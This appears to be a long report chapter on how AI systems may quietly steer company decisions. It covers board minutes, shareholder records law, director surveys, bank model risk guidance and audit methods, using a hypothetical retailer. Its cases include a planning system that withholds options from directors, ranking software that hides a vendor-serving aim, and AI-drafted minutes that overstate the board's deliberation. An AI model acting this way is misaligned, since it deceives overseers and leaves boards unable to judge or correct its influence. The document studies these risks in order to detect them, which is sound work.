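
The court found that the silence made the claim plausible enough to proceed. It did not find that the directors had acted in bad faith, because at that stage it had to draw every fair inference in the shareholder's favor.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors over the safety of the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim. The court was willing to assume that any evidence in the directors' favor would have appeared in the records Boeing handed over, according to Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021). So if the directors had discussed safety properly, Boeing's records should have shown it. The case later settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

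Both cases involved a subject that the board obviously should have discussed. A judge can notice that an ice cream maker's minutes never mention listeria, but someone reading the retailer's minutes would notice that they never mention turning stores into showrooms only if they knew that the planning system had drafted such a plan.

### What shareholders can inspect

Shareholders of Delaware companies often request records under section 220 of the state's corporation law before they sue. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) explains that courts had steadily extended access from formal documents, such as minutes, to emails and texts. The legislature narrowed that access in March 2025, and the Delaware Code now lists nine kinds of record, including board minutes and the materials a board received "in connection with actions taken". *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025), from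 the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that the list does not include informal email.

A shareholder with a proper purpose could therefore see the retailer's board paper and its three plans. The eight discarded plans never went to the board, so they are not on the list. Before the amendment, a court might have ordered the retailer to produce planners' emails about the discarded plans.

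Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) notes that a court can now order other records in only two circumstances. If the company lacks certain basic records, such as board minutes, the court may order their "functional equivalent". Otherwise, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that specific further records are necessary, which is hard to do if the shareholder does not know those records exist.

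The shareholder also needs a reason to ask. A shareholder investigating wrongdoing must show a credible basis for suspecting it, but leaving small towns is lawful. In the accumulated decisions case the board took no action, so the retailer could argue that stock reports sent to directors for information are outside the list.

The statute may leave another gap as directors start to question AI systems directly. If the directors learned about the store plan by asking an assistant and received no written paper, it isn't clear whether the assistant's answers would count as materials provided to the board. The exception for missing records covers missing minutes but not missing board papers.

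Directors have much wider access than shareholders. They can examine the listed records and "other corporate records" for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and the company has to prove that a purpose is improper. A single director could therefore ask for all eleven plans. The amendment makes shareholders less likely to discover an AI system's influence, but it does not stop a director from doing so.

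It may also encourage longer minutes. A company with thorough formal records has a better chance of keeping its emails private, so lawyers have a reason to want more in the minutes than they used to.

### From the sales data to the minutes

Minutes record only the last part of a decision. At the retailer, an AI system could select, summarize or rank information at seven points before and after the vote.

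| Step | What an AI system may do | What the retailer usually keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Sales data | Choose the years and stores to analyze | The data, but perhaps not the reason for the choice |
| Options | Draft plans and score them | Logs, if somebody turned them on |
| Board paper | Pick three plans and recommend one | The final paper |
| Finance review | Check figures and summarize the paper | A sign-off |
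| Agenda | Suggest topics and how long to spend on them | The final agenda |
| Directors' preparation | Summarize the papers and suggest questions | Usually nothing |
| Minutes | Condense the discussion | The approved minutes |

Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that in April Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board's work. Executives and directors reportedly use it to plan agendas and prepare analysis.

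Each summary can leave something out. Suppose the planning system's full analysis warns that small-town customers rarely buy furniture online. If the board paper, the finance team's summary and a director's own summary each have an 80% chance of keeping the warning, it has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of reaching the director. This figure treats the three chances as independent, which they would not really be. If the same model writes all three summaries, it may keep or drop the same kinds of warning each time, so some kinds would almost never reach the board.

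In the filtered options case, the minutes are accurate and show nothing wrong. The directors received a paper, considered three options and chose the second. The important choice, cutting eleven plans to three, was made before the meeting, and nobody in the room knew about it. More detailed minutes would not help much. A full transcript would show an hour of intelligent questions about the three plans, and would probably make a reader more confident that the directors had set the strategy.

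### What a useful record would hold

A better record would start before the meeting and could fit on a page attached to the board paper. For the store plan, it might contain the following:

- The planning system, in its June version, drafted eleven plans from five years of sales data. Two people in finance checked the figures but drafted no plans themselves.
- Eight plans did not reach the board. Seven were versions of the three in the paper. The eighth would turn small-town stores into showrooms, and the system ranked it fifth.
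- The head of stores disagreed with the recommendation because the sales data did not count customers who visited a store and then bought online.
- The board would reconsider if more than a quarter of online customers in small towns had visited a store first.

The last item is probably the most useful. It gives the company something to check next year, and a board that cannot say what would change its mind may not have understood why it agreed. The second item would let a director ask about showrooms before the vote. It has to describe the discarded plan, because just saying that the system considered eleven options would only make the paper look more thorough.

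This would take little time if the retailer limited it to large commitments. If the board makes ten such decisions a year and each page takes a planner four hours, the total is one working week. Doing it for every product range would take much longer.

Legal exposure is a more serious objection. Shareholders could inspect the page, so if the closures failed, the showroom plan would appear in the complaint. But Delaware courts protect directors who considered an alternative and rejected it in good faith, even if they chose badly. Although the page would make the directors' decision easier to criticize, it would also help show that they had made one. The retailer could keep the list of discarded plans in management's files, where directors and internal auditors could read it but most shareholders could not. That would still help the board, provided the board paper told directors that the list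 existed.

The page could also become a formality. If a template requires discarded options, the planning system can supply weak ones to make the one it recommends look good, and planners can paste in the same dissent every time. An internal auditor could compare a few pages with the system's logs to check that they list every discarded option, and could also ask how often directors had requested a discarded plan. If none had done so in three years, the pages would probably not be worth the time.

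### How many directors use AI

Most directors who answer surveys now use AI for board work. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) reports that 82% of 104 surveyed directors of US public companies had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. About 30% had used it to summarize board papers or other meeting materials. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) puts use at 92%, but OnBoard sells software to boards, and the governance professionals it surveyed may be keener on technology than most directors. NHH's *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms* reports that three in four of 777 board members in Norway use AI. The researchers recruited partly through LinkedIn groups, so this figure may be high too.

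Company rules have not kept up with directors' use of AI. In Nolen's survey, 54% of directors said their company had no guidance on directors' use of AI, and 6% reported a formal policy for the board. The Society for Corporate Governance's *AI Growth in Directors' Use Outpacing Governance* (2026) adds that 24% had a company-wide policy that applied to directors and 15% had an informal one. NHH's *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* reports that more than four in five respondents had no formal guidelines.

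Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed mainly corporate secretaries, company lawyers and other governance staff in March and April. At public companies, 71% of them did not know whether their directors had used AI to prepare for or run meetings in the past six months. Only 7% knew of any use in strategy work. These figures are compatible with Nolen's, which come from directors describing their own use. Deloitte's figures suggest that minutes would seldom mention a director's AI summary, because the secretary would not know about it.

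Existing policies mostly deal with other risks. In Deloitte's survey, 28% of public companies had guidance on the security, confidentiality or legal privilege of board materials, and 21% on legal, disclosure or record-keeping questions. Only 8% expected directors to have a person review AI output or to check its sources and accuracy. A summary that omits a warning is unlikely to embarrass anyone the way a leaked board paper would, because nobody finds out about the omission.

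### Does AI leave boards less informed?

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2025, last revised August 2026), Ferreira and Li offer a theory of why a chief executive with an AI adviser might tell the board less. In their model, the board both advises the chief executive and decides whether to replace her, and these roles conflict.

The chief executive first looks for a possible deal, at a personal cost *c*. Half the time she can assess it correctly herself. If she can't, she may ask the board, which gets the right answer with probability 1 − *η*. But only chief executives who need help ask for it, so asking reveals that she is probably less able than a replacement. With probability *π*, the board is tough and dismisses her, and she loses the private value of her job, *B*. If the deal succeeds, she earns a bonus, *w*.

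An AI system gives her another choice. It solves the problem with probability *κ*, which is lower than the board's, but she can consult it in private. She will still go to the board only if

(1 − *η*)*w* + (1 − *π*)*B* ≥ *κw* + *B*.

The left side is what she expects if she asks the board, and the right side is what she expects if she uses AI and keeps quiet. Rearranging gives *π* ≤ (1 − *η* − *κ*)*w*/*B*. If shareholders want her to keep talking to the board, then the better the AI is, the less willing the board can be to dismiss her.

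Shareholders choose the board and the CEO's bonus. The bonus must be large enough that the CEO looks for deals, and the smallest one that achieves this is 2*c*/(1 + *κ*). This minimum falls as AI improves, because a deal she cannot assess herself is no longer wasted if she keeps it from the board. But a smaller bonus gives her less reason to seek the board's better advice, so shareholders must choose an even friendlier board.

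Ferreira and Li illustrate the model with *η* = 0.4, *B* = 0.048 and *c* = 0.02. Without AI, the bonus is 0.04 and there is a 50% chance that the board is tough. With an AI that solves 20% of the problems the chief executive cannot, the bonus falls to 0.033 and the chance of a tough board falls to about 28%. The chief executive is no better off, because the lower pay exactly offsets the benefit of a safer job. Shareholders are worse off because they keep weak chief executives for longer.

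In this outcome she still consults the board and never uses the AI instead, but having that option causes the harm. If the retailer kept its old board and bonus, she would expect 0.048 from consulting the board and 0.056 from keeping quiet, so she would keep quiet. That result is more worrying for quiet steering, because most companies probably won't redesign their boards in response to a chatbot.

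AI can also make the chief executive better at assessing deals. In that case, shareholders gain overall, although the board still becomes less independent.

The model has limits. It assumes that the board gives better advice than the AI, and if that stops being true, the chief executive has no reason to ask the board. It also lets shareholders choose any degree of board independence, whereas US stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, though companies could still pick friendlier people who meet the formal definition. The board has to approve a plan to close forty stores, so a chief executive can't keep it from directors, but she can keep to herself that she couldn't tell whether the plan was good and trusted the planning system. In a post for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, Ferreira describes a similar problem with acquisitions,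 where a chief executive who has AI analysis may involve directors later and show them less of how she reached her decision.

### The case that AI helps boards

Larcker and colleagues expect the opposite effect, because directors with their own AI tools would depend less on management. Some practices in Birchall's article support this view. A director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks an AI system to argue against every deal. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, says a director she has known for years now asks questions they would never have asked before.

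Ferreira and Li agree that AI can make the board a better adviser and so give the chief executive more reason to consult it, but the improvement has to be large. In their example, if an AI solves only 20% of the chief executive's hard problems, the board would have to raise its own success rate from 60% to 92% to restore the original level of independence.

They also consider a board that uses AI to discover deals the chief executive has not disclosed. This changes nothing in their model, because shareholders have already arranged her pay and the board so that she prefers to disclose. They acknowledge that it would help if the board could prove she had withheld something and penalize her for it, but they assume the board cannot get such proof. Logs of what executives ask the company's AI systems might sometimes provide it, although an executive could avoid those logs by using a personal account.

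Directors' tools are limited by the data they can reach. An assistant that reads only the board papers can find inconsistencies and suggest questions, but it cannot find eight plans that are missing from those papers. An assistant with access to the planning system's files could find them. The surveys suggest that most directors have the first kind, if any. In Deloitte's survey, 47% of public companies did not expressly support AI in board work, and only 14% said that approved tools were available for it or used by default.

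Both sides could be right about different companies. A test would need chief executives who gained access to capable AI for reasons unrelated to their companies' performance, such as the order in which a vendor released its product. If Ferreira and Li are right, those companies should later have friendlier boards, lower incentive pay and fewer dismissals. Their prediction holds only if the company's other uses of AI stay the same, which will be difficult to arrange.

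To test how AI affects what directors know, researchers could count how often management brings the board a question that management has not yet answered, and measure how long before a vote directors first hear of a plan. Fewer open questions and shorter notice would support Ferreira and Li, while more proposals that directors send back or change would support Larcker and colleagues. The surveys measure none of this, so they show that directors use AI but not whether AI has made them better informed.

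### Minutes drafted by AI

McEnteggart says that boards mostly use AI to summarize papers and tidy up minutes. An AI draft may well be more accurate than a secretary's memory, but tidying can easily make the minutes look better than the meeting was. After *Marchand* and Boeing, a company wants its minutes to show that directors discussed important risks. A system trained on thousands of well-written minutes may write that the directors discussed the risks in detail when one director asked one question. It may also reduce an objection to the words "following discussion".

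Directors normally approve minutes at their next meeting, often weeks later, and few will remember the discussion well enough to correct an account that reads well but is wrong. If an AI system drafts the minutes using the board paper, it may record the paper's reasons for a decision as the board's reasons. For example, the directors might have chosen to close stores because they disliked the debt in another option, but the minutes would record that they agreed with the paper's demand forecast.

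A recording or transcript would help catch such errors, but companies often prefer not to have one. A shareholder who is already in litigation can still seek documents that section 220 does not cover, so the full transcript, including offhand remarks, could end up in court. As a reasonable compromise, the secretary could write down the decision, the main reason for it and any dissent before seeing the AI draft, and ask the directors to confirm those points before the meeting ends.

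### Minutes and papers in the four hard cases

A fuller record helps most when the system has filtered the options. If the board paper lists the discarded plans, a director can ask about showrooms. The list doesn't help if the system never recorded the missing option, or if the person preparing the list uses the same system to choose which discarded plans to mention.

In the routine approval and accumulated decisions cases, there is no board paper to improve, because neither change came to a vote. But once a year, an internal auditor could list the largest changes in what the retailer sells, where it sells and whom it depends on, and then look for the minute that approved each one. The auditor would find no minute approving the disappearance of solid wood furniture or the 42% cut in small-town stores' stock. This would not prove that software was responsible, since middle managers have always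 changed strategy without telling the board. But it would show the directors which large changes they had not approved, and the auditor would not need access to any AI system.

The same search could give a first hint in the concealed aim case, because most of the retailer's sofas now travel through one freight network and the minutes give no reason. If the papers named the ranking software's vendor, that might help a director who knew that the vendor owned the network. Otherwise the papers would contain only the software's explanation, that the suppliers ranked first on price and reliability.

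## Model risk management

A firm can have internal controls and keep board minutes without anyone testing the forecasts behind its plans. Banks do test their forecasts, a practice they call model risk management. They do so because they use models to price loans, value investments and estimate losses, and a faulty model can cost them a lot of money before anyone notices.

The classic description is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. US regulators replaced it with a shorter document in April 2026, but the older text explains the method in more detail.

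It gives two main causes of model risk. A model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit. Role drift can lead to such misuse. At the furniture retailer, a forecast of sofa sales could be accurate enough for ordering stock but a poor basis for deciding which stores to close.

### The method step by step

A bank begins with an inventory of its models, including those in development or recently retired. Each entry should give the model's purpose, its actual or expected use, any restrictions, its inputs and outputs, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned tests. Some inputs come from other models, so the inventory can also show which models depend on others.

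The bank then decides which models matter most. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two documents, notes that the 2011 text mentioned this step but gave no framework for it. Under the newer text, the bank considers a model's purpose together with its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to business decisions. At the retailer, a forecast that guides $200 million of furniture orders would rank above one that schedules window cleaning.

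People who neither built the model nor use it should validate it by examining its assumptions and data, comparing it with other approaches, and changing its inputs slightly to see how much the output changes. If low sales on one rainy Saturday can move a store from the "keep" list to the "close" list, the model is too unstable for that decision.

Validators also compare forecasts with results. In back-testing, they do this for a period whose data the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose a retailer's model forecasts a range for monthly sales at each of 200 stores, and 90% of the results should fall inside their ranges. About 20 stores should miss. If 60 of the stores are in small towns, about 6 of the misses should be there. If 16 of 20 misses are there, the model works poorly in small towns even though the total number of misses is as expected. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommend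 checking models of trading losses for clusters of misses, and the retailer could do the same with its sales forecasts.

Testing continues once the model is in use. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to review every model at least once a year and to analyze overrides, the cases in which people ignore, change or reverse a model's output.

The guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed and objective people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on these people's incentives, competence and influence. A junior analyst might spot a flaw in the planning system but lack the standing to delay a board paper. According to the guidance, one sign of influence is a pattern of cases in which validators' findings changed a model or its use. A board could ask for a list of those cases, and should find out why if the list is empty after three years.

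Users are less dependable critics, because they seldom object to results that benefit them. Suppose a model sets sales targets for 100 stores, with half the targets $10,000 too high and half $10,000 too low. Store managers, whose bonuses depend on the targets, complain about 40 of the high ones and get them corrected. The model's errors originally cancelled out, but the corrections leave the targets $400,000 too low in total.

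### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks.

Under the new guidance, a model is a "complex quantitative method" or system that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. The word "complex" is new. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A bank tool like Cigna's PxDx, which compares claims with a list, would probably not count as a model.

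The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", a reason the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats. A footnote adds that a bank's general risk management and governance should still determine how it controls them. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that such systems still fall under the general expectations that regulators apply to all of a bank's activities.

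Regulators will no longer criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. A bank that stops validating its models is therefore unlikely to face action under the guidance until the neglect is serious enough to count as unsafe or unsound.

Sullivan & Cromwell list several details that the agencies dropped, including the annual review of each model, the board's yearly review of model policies, and contingency plans in case a vendor's model becomes unavailable. The agencies also dropped the passage on overrides. Banks are free to keep these practices.

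Excluding generative AI leaves banks with the least specific guidance for the systems most likely to draft their plans. There is a reasonable argument for the exclusion. Back-testing needs a number to compare with a result, which a board paper as a whole doesn't supply, and detailed tests written in 2026 might be out of date within a year. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". In April the agencies said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

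If the retailer were a bank, its statistical demand forecast would be a model under either version, but drafting the store plans would not. Even the 2011 definition required a quantitative output, although a footnote said that banks should also rigorously control methods that are more qualitative.

### The OCC's guide for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners, filled part of the gap on November 4, 2026. It creates no new duties. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the framework still shows what examiners may look at.

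The framework has sixteen components. The OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic AI than the April guidance, which covers other models. One component is human oversight, which Morrison Foerster summarizes as follows. A human "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". The range managers in the routine approval case would be in the loop if an approval that takes less than a minute counts as a review.

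Under the framework's illustrative risk tiers, a bank may classify a system by the potential consequences of its use, how much agency people have given it and how closely they oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

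That ranking makes sense for payments, but it could mislead a board about strategy. The retailer's planning system only helped with drafting, yet it determined which plans the directors saw. An examiner who regarded drafting the options as part of making the decision could still rank such a system high, because Morrison Foerster's list of relevant factors includes the consequence of the decision and whether the bank could reverse it.

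The framework brings back, as an option, some of what the agencies excluded in April. Examiners may find model risk principles useful for validating and monitoring AI, with adjustments for systems that can give different answers to the same question or that a vendor keeps updating. A bank may also document what a system is and is not for, who may use it, and when a person must review or suspend it. However, the framework suggests doing this before deployment and after a material change, so a bank could miss gradual drift in the system's role.

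Documentation and internal audit belong to a group of components called assurance, which covers evidence that a bank's controls continue to work. Morrison Foerster lists important uses, accountable owners, significant changes, incidents and concentrations as topics that a bank's internal reports may cover. Information about concentrations could help a board see whether many decisions depend on one system. But none of the listed topics would show how often a system had changed a decision.

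The OCC disclosed in a footnote that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. The disclosure is welcome, but it doesn't show which ideas came from the system or what the human changed. If a bank described its own decisions in the same words, an examiner could not tell how much AI had shaped them.

### State examiners and Britain

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. The playbook could matter most for smaller banks, since the federal guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

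Federal regulators also want to know whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, October 2026). The article's sources worried mostly about cyberattacks and agents that escape control. A planning system that stays within its permissions and drafts persuasive papers would not raise either concern.

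Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, has its own statement on model risk, SS1/23. According to a blog post by quintona in *Agent Risk Management*, the statement's five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and mitigants. The post adds that the regulator considers these principles relevant to AI in modeling, whereas the US agencies excluded generative and agentic AI. The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. But the British principles are also about models, so a bank could follow them closely without learning who or what shaped its strategy.

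### Why accuracy is not enough

Model risk management helps a bank find out whether a model is good enough to rely on. To detect quiet steering, a board has to examine a decision and ask who or what shaped it, and whether people could judge and refuse the AI system's advice.

Good test results can increase a system's effective control. In Aghion and Tirole's model, superiors check less as proposals improve, so managers who hear that a system has passed validation have a sensible reason to stop checking its work.

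Accuracy is also only part of what makes advice good. Two planning systems could each work out what every plan is worth 90% of the time, and so get the same score for accuracy. Each would then propose the plan it ranks highest, which might be worth 80% as much as the best plan on average for one system and 50% for the other. If the best plan is worth $10 million and the directors have no information of their own, the first system's proposals would be worth $7.2 million on average and the second's $4.5 million. A validator would find the difference only by examining the criteria each system uses to choose a plan.

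The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance uses "exposure" to mean the significance of a model's output to business decisions, but its example measure, portfolio size, shows how much is at stake rather than how much the model influences decisions. Two models that each advise on $200 million of orders have the same exposure by size, even if buyers follow one without checking its advice and ignore the other.

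Override records are more informative. The 2011 guidance treats a high override rate as a sign that a model needs work, which is right if the aim is accuracy. A board worried about quiet steering should be at least as interested in a rate near zero. In the routine approval case, managers rejected 6 of 100 recommendations, and a validator could easily take that as evidence that the planning system was working well.

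The Federal Reserve and OCC also told banks to track how well overrides turn out, which could help show whether the managers are deferring too much. If 5 of the 6 ranges they kept against the system's advice sold well, they probably know things the system doesn't and should look harder at the other 94 recommendations. But they may have overridden the system only when they were surest, so their judgment on the rest could be worse.

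### When every model passes

Both versions of the guidance tell banks to consider their models together, because models can interact or share data and assumptions. At the retailer, for example, two models could each pass their tests and still shrink the business.

One model forecasts that each small-town store will sell as much next quarter as it did last quarter. Another sets each store's stock at 95% of the forecast, because unsold furniture is expensive to keep. Demand stays the same, but the stores sell out and sales fall by 5%. The next forecast starts from the lower figure, and after eight quarters sales have fallen by about 34% (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

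If the validators allow forecast errors of up to 10%, the forecast passes every quarter. The stock model also works as its designers intended. The model inventory might not reveal the loop, since it could list the forecast's input as sales data, with no mention that the stock model affects those sales.

A careful validator could still find the problem, because the forecast is too high eight times in a row. That would happen only once in 256 times if errors in either direction were equally likely. A review of the design could find it sooner, because the forecast uses past sales as a stand-in for demand, and under the 2011 guidance, banks should identify and justify such stand-ins.

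Validation would help less if every model were accurate. One of the retailer's models might correctly predict that deliveries to small towns cost more, another that city customers buy more cushions with their sofas, and a third that city sites earn more per square foot. Each forecast would support a small shift toward cities, and together the shifts would amount to a strategy. Whether that strategy is right depends partly on what the retailer's owners and directors want, which back-testing cannot determine.

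### An inventory of decisions

Neither version of the guidance asks banks to list their important decisions as well as their models. The retailer could keep both lists, which would contain different information about the same store plan.

| | Model inventory | Decision inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Planning system, June version | Which stores to close |
| People | An owner in finance and a validator in risk | The board decides, on a proposal from the chief executive |
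| System's role | Forecasts demand | Drafted eleven plans, chose three and wrote the paper |
| Main test | How far forecasts differed from sales | Whether anyone drafted a plan without the system |
| Criteria | Accuracy targets | What the plan should achieve, and who chose that aim |
| Reason for a new review | A new version or worse forecasts | The system takes over another part of the work |

Linking the lists would show which decisions each system affects. If one demand forecast feeds nine of the retailer's twelve largest decisions, a tendency to underestimate demand in small towns could push all nine in the same direction. The forecast is a single line in the model inventory, and each of its uses might look too small to deserve attention.

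A decision inventory could also record how far a system's role has grown. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports that Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, advised banks to set controls between the stages of adopting AI. In this account, AI first supplies inputs to people's decisions, then becomes a co-pilot, and finally acts as an agent. The retailer could require approval before a system moves to the next stage.

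However, those stages mostly measure how independently a system acts, and the planning system gained influence without any power to close a store. The inventory would need to record separately whether a system gathers facts, drafts options, ranks them or writes the recommendation. The retailer would then notice when the planning system moved from forecasting demand to choosing what the board sees.

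The inventory may be incomplete, because a planner might not mention asking a chatbot for ideas, and nobody lists a decision the company doesn't know it is making. To cover gradual changes, it should include standing permissions, such as the stock agent's right to move furniture between stores, and the total change since a person last approved the result. Twelve large decisions and twenty permissions, at two hours per entry each quarter, would take 256 hours a year, or just over six weeks of one person's time.

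### What other companies can borrow

*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners can use existing tools to check that AI operates safely. Much of the method in the 2011 guidance would also work outside banking, although a furniture retailer, for example, has no bank examiner and probably no team of validators. Such a company could start with the few systems that feed its largest decisions and hire an outside validator for those. The guidance says that somebody inside should still be able to understand and evaluate the outsider's work, which is good advice for any company that buys AI.

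It also suggests ways to test software whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. The customer can change the inputs and see how the output changes, compare the output with another source, and check the results against its own experience. A large bank may also persuade a vendor to share its test results, but a mid-sized retailer has less bargaining power and would do best to ask for them before signing the contract.

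Reporting results under different assumptions also helps. The retailer's board paper might show that closing forty stores is the best plan if at least 30% of the lost sales move online, but that closing fifteen is better if only 20% do. The directors could then argue about an assumption they understand, instead of just accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

Effective challenge would be even more useful if companies applied it to decisions. The retailer could ask a senior person outside finance to argue for a different store plan, and let that person delay the paper. It could then record how often such challenges changed a plan, as a bank can record how often validation changed a model.

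### The method in the four hard cases

In the routine approval case, a bank that still followed the 2011 guidance would have the override records and might discover that managers had stopped overriding. But its validators would mainly look for errors in the planning system. If they found none, their report could make managers even less likely to open the analysis.

In the filtered options case, validators could approve the demand forecast without anyone examining how the system cut eleven plans to three. But the system scored each plan, and a validator could test those scores like any other estimate. The showroom plan ranked fifth. If it rose to second when the system counted customers who visited a store before buying online, the directors would know that a small change in assumptions could have put it among the three plans they saw. The 2026 guidance wouldn't prompt this test for a generative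 system, but a company could still run it.

A bank following the OCC's framework would take a system like the stock agent in the accumulated decisions case seriously, because it can act without asking. The framework would also encourage the bank to have a person monitor the agent and be able to stop it. That person could use a limit on the total change in small-town stock to decide when to stop the agent. Accuracy tests would not help with that decision, because the agent is right that sofas sell faster in cities.

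Validation is most likely to detect steering in the concealed aim case, because later results can reveal errors in the supplier scores. Suppliers in the vendor's freight network get inflated scores, so on average they should perform slightly worse than other suppliers with the same score. The retailer could also enter the same supplier twice, changing only the freight company, and see whether the score changes. Both tests require somebody to suspect that freight matters, and the second works only if the software lets the retailer change the freight company.

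## Algorithmic audits of decisions

Validation can show that the furniture retailer's planning system forecasts well, but not whether it pushes the company in a particular direction. An algorithmic audit can test for that directly. The auditor first defines what would count as a problem, such as the system recommending closure more often for small-town stores than for city stores with the same figures, and then checks whether it occurs.

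### Who audits and what they examine

In work on AI, an audit is first-party if the company's own staff conduct it, second-party if the company hires an outside firm to do it, and third-party if people with no contract with the company, such as academics or reporters, do it. Usage varies, and in quality management a second-party audit usually means a customer's check on a supplier. Companies often describe a hired firm's audit as independent, although the company chose the firm, pays it and supplies the data.

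Audits also differ in what they examine. A process audit checks how a company manages a system, for example whether anyone tested it before use. An output audit checks what the system recommends, and an audit of effects checks what the company does differently because of it. The retailer's supplier-ranking software could pass a process audit and still fail an output audit because it favors one freight network. If the buyers ignored the rankings, an audit of effects would find nothing wrong. Effects matter most for quiet steering, but they are the hardest to audit because nobody can see what the company would have done without the system.

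### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

In a blind test, managers decide a sample of cases before seeing the system's recommendation, then make a final decision after seeing it. Suppose the retailer's range managers do this for 200 product ranges. Their first decision differs from the recommendation in 50 cases, and they adopt the recommendation in 40 of those. The influence rate is therefore 20% (40 of 200), and the managers switch in 80% of disagreements.

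The auditor can then ask managers why they switched. A manager who cites a sales figure she had overlooked has used the system as decision support, while one who never opened the analysis has deferred to it.

At 15 minutes per range, the test takes 50 hours of managers' time. It probably understates the system's usual influence, because people take more care when they know an auditor will compare their answers. The system can also still influence a manager's "blind" decision if the manager uses a sales summary it wrote.

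### Changing a detail that should not matter

An auditor can also give the system two copies of the same file that differ in one feature. Suppose the auditor takes 400 past store files and makes a small-town version and a city version of each, with identical sales, rent and staff costs. The system gives the same answer to both versions of 354 files. For 38 files it recommends closing only the small-town store, and for the other 8 only the city store. Random variation would split those 46 files about evenly, so the system is very likely treating small towns differently.

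This test takes little more than computing time and a few days' work. Because a generative model can give different answers to the same input, the auditor should also submit some identical pairs to see how often the answers differ by chance.

The directors should decide before the test that the feature should not matter, because afterward it will be tempting to justify whatever the system did. The choice can be disputed. A planner could reasonably argue that small towns are losing population, which would justify closing their stores even if current sales are equal.

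The test can miss a bias that operates through a related feature. If the system scores stores lower for being far from a warehouse, and most of those stores are in small towns, changing only the town's size will not reveal the bias against small towns. The test also covers only the system's output, so it cannot show whether anyone follows the advice.

### Withholding the system

The most direct way to measure an AI system's effects is to withhold it from a random share of decisions and compare the results with the rest. The share has to be random because managers who chose which cases to handle without the system would probably choose the easy ones.

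Suppose the retailer's buyers place 2,000 randomly chosen orders without the supplier rankings. They use the vendor's freight network for 50% of these orders and for 62% of the orders they place with the rankings. This means the software raised the network's share by about 12 percentage points. That figure already accounts for the recommendations buyers rejected. If the software normally saves $50 an order, the test costs the retailer $100,000 in lost savings.

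A test that withholds an AI system's rankings from buyers will underestimate the system's influence if buyers still choose the same suppliers out of habit. The test also works only for decisions that a company makes often. A retailer that closes forty stores with a planning system's help cannot close another forty without it for comparison.

### How many decisions an audit needs

Suppose an AI system tilts decisions only slightly, so that when two options are equally good, the company picks the more cautious one 55% of the time instead of 50%. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction (5% two-sided significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real tilt (80% power) needs

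*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

comparable decisions. A board makes perhaps twenty large decisions a year.

| Share of even choices that go one way | Decisions needed | Years at twenty a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 | 39 |
| 60% | about 194 | 10 |
| 70% | about 47 | more than 2 |

In a single year, at least 15 of the 20 decisions would have to go the same way before the auditor could rule out chance at the 5% level. A 55% tilt would produce 15 or more cautious decisions only about one year in 18.

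Even 39 years of a board's own records cannot reveal a tilt this small. Decisions such as a warehouse lease, a merger and a new chief executive's pay are not comparable, and few of a board's decisions are real choices.

Firms make more lower-level decisions, but a withholding test also needs more of them, because the auditor has to estimate the rate both with and without the system. Detecting the same tilt takes about 1,565 decisions in each group. The range managers make 400 decisions a year, so the test would take nearly eight years.

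### Do constructed cases resemble real use?

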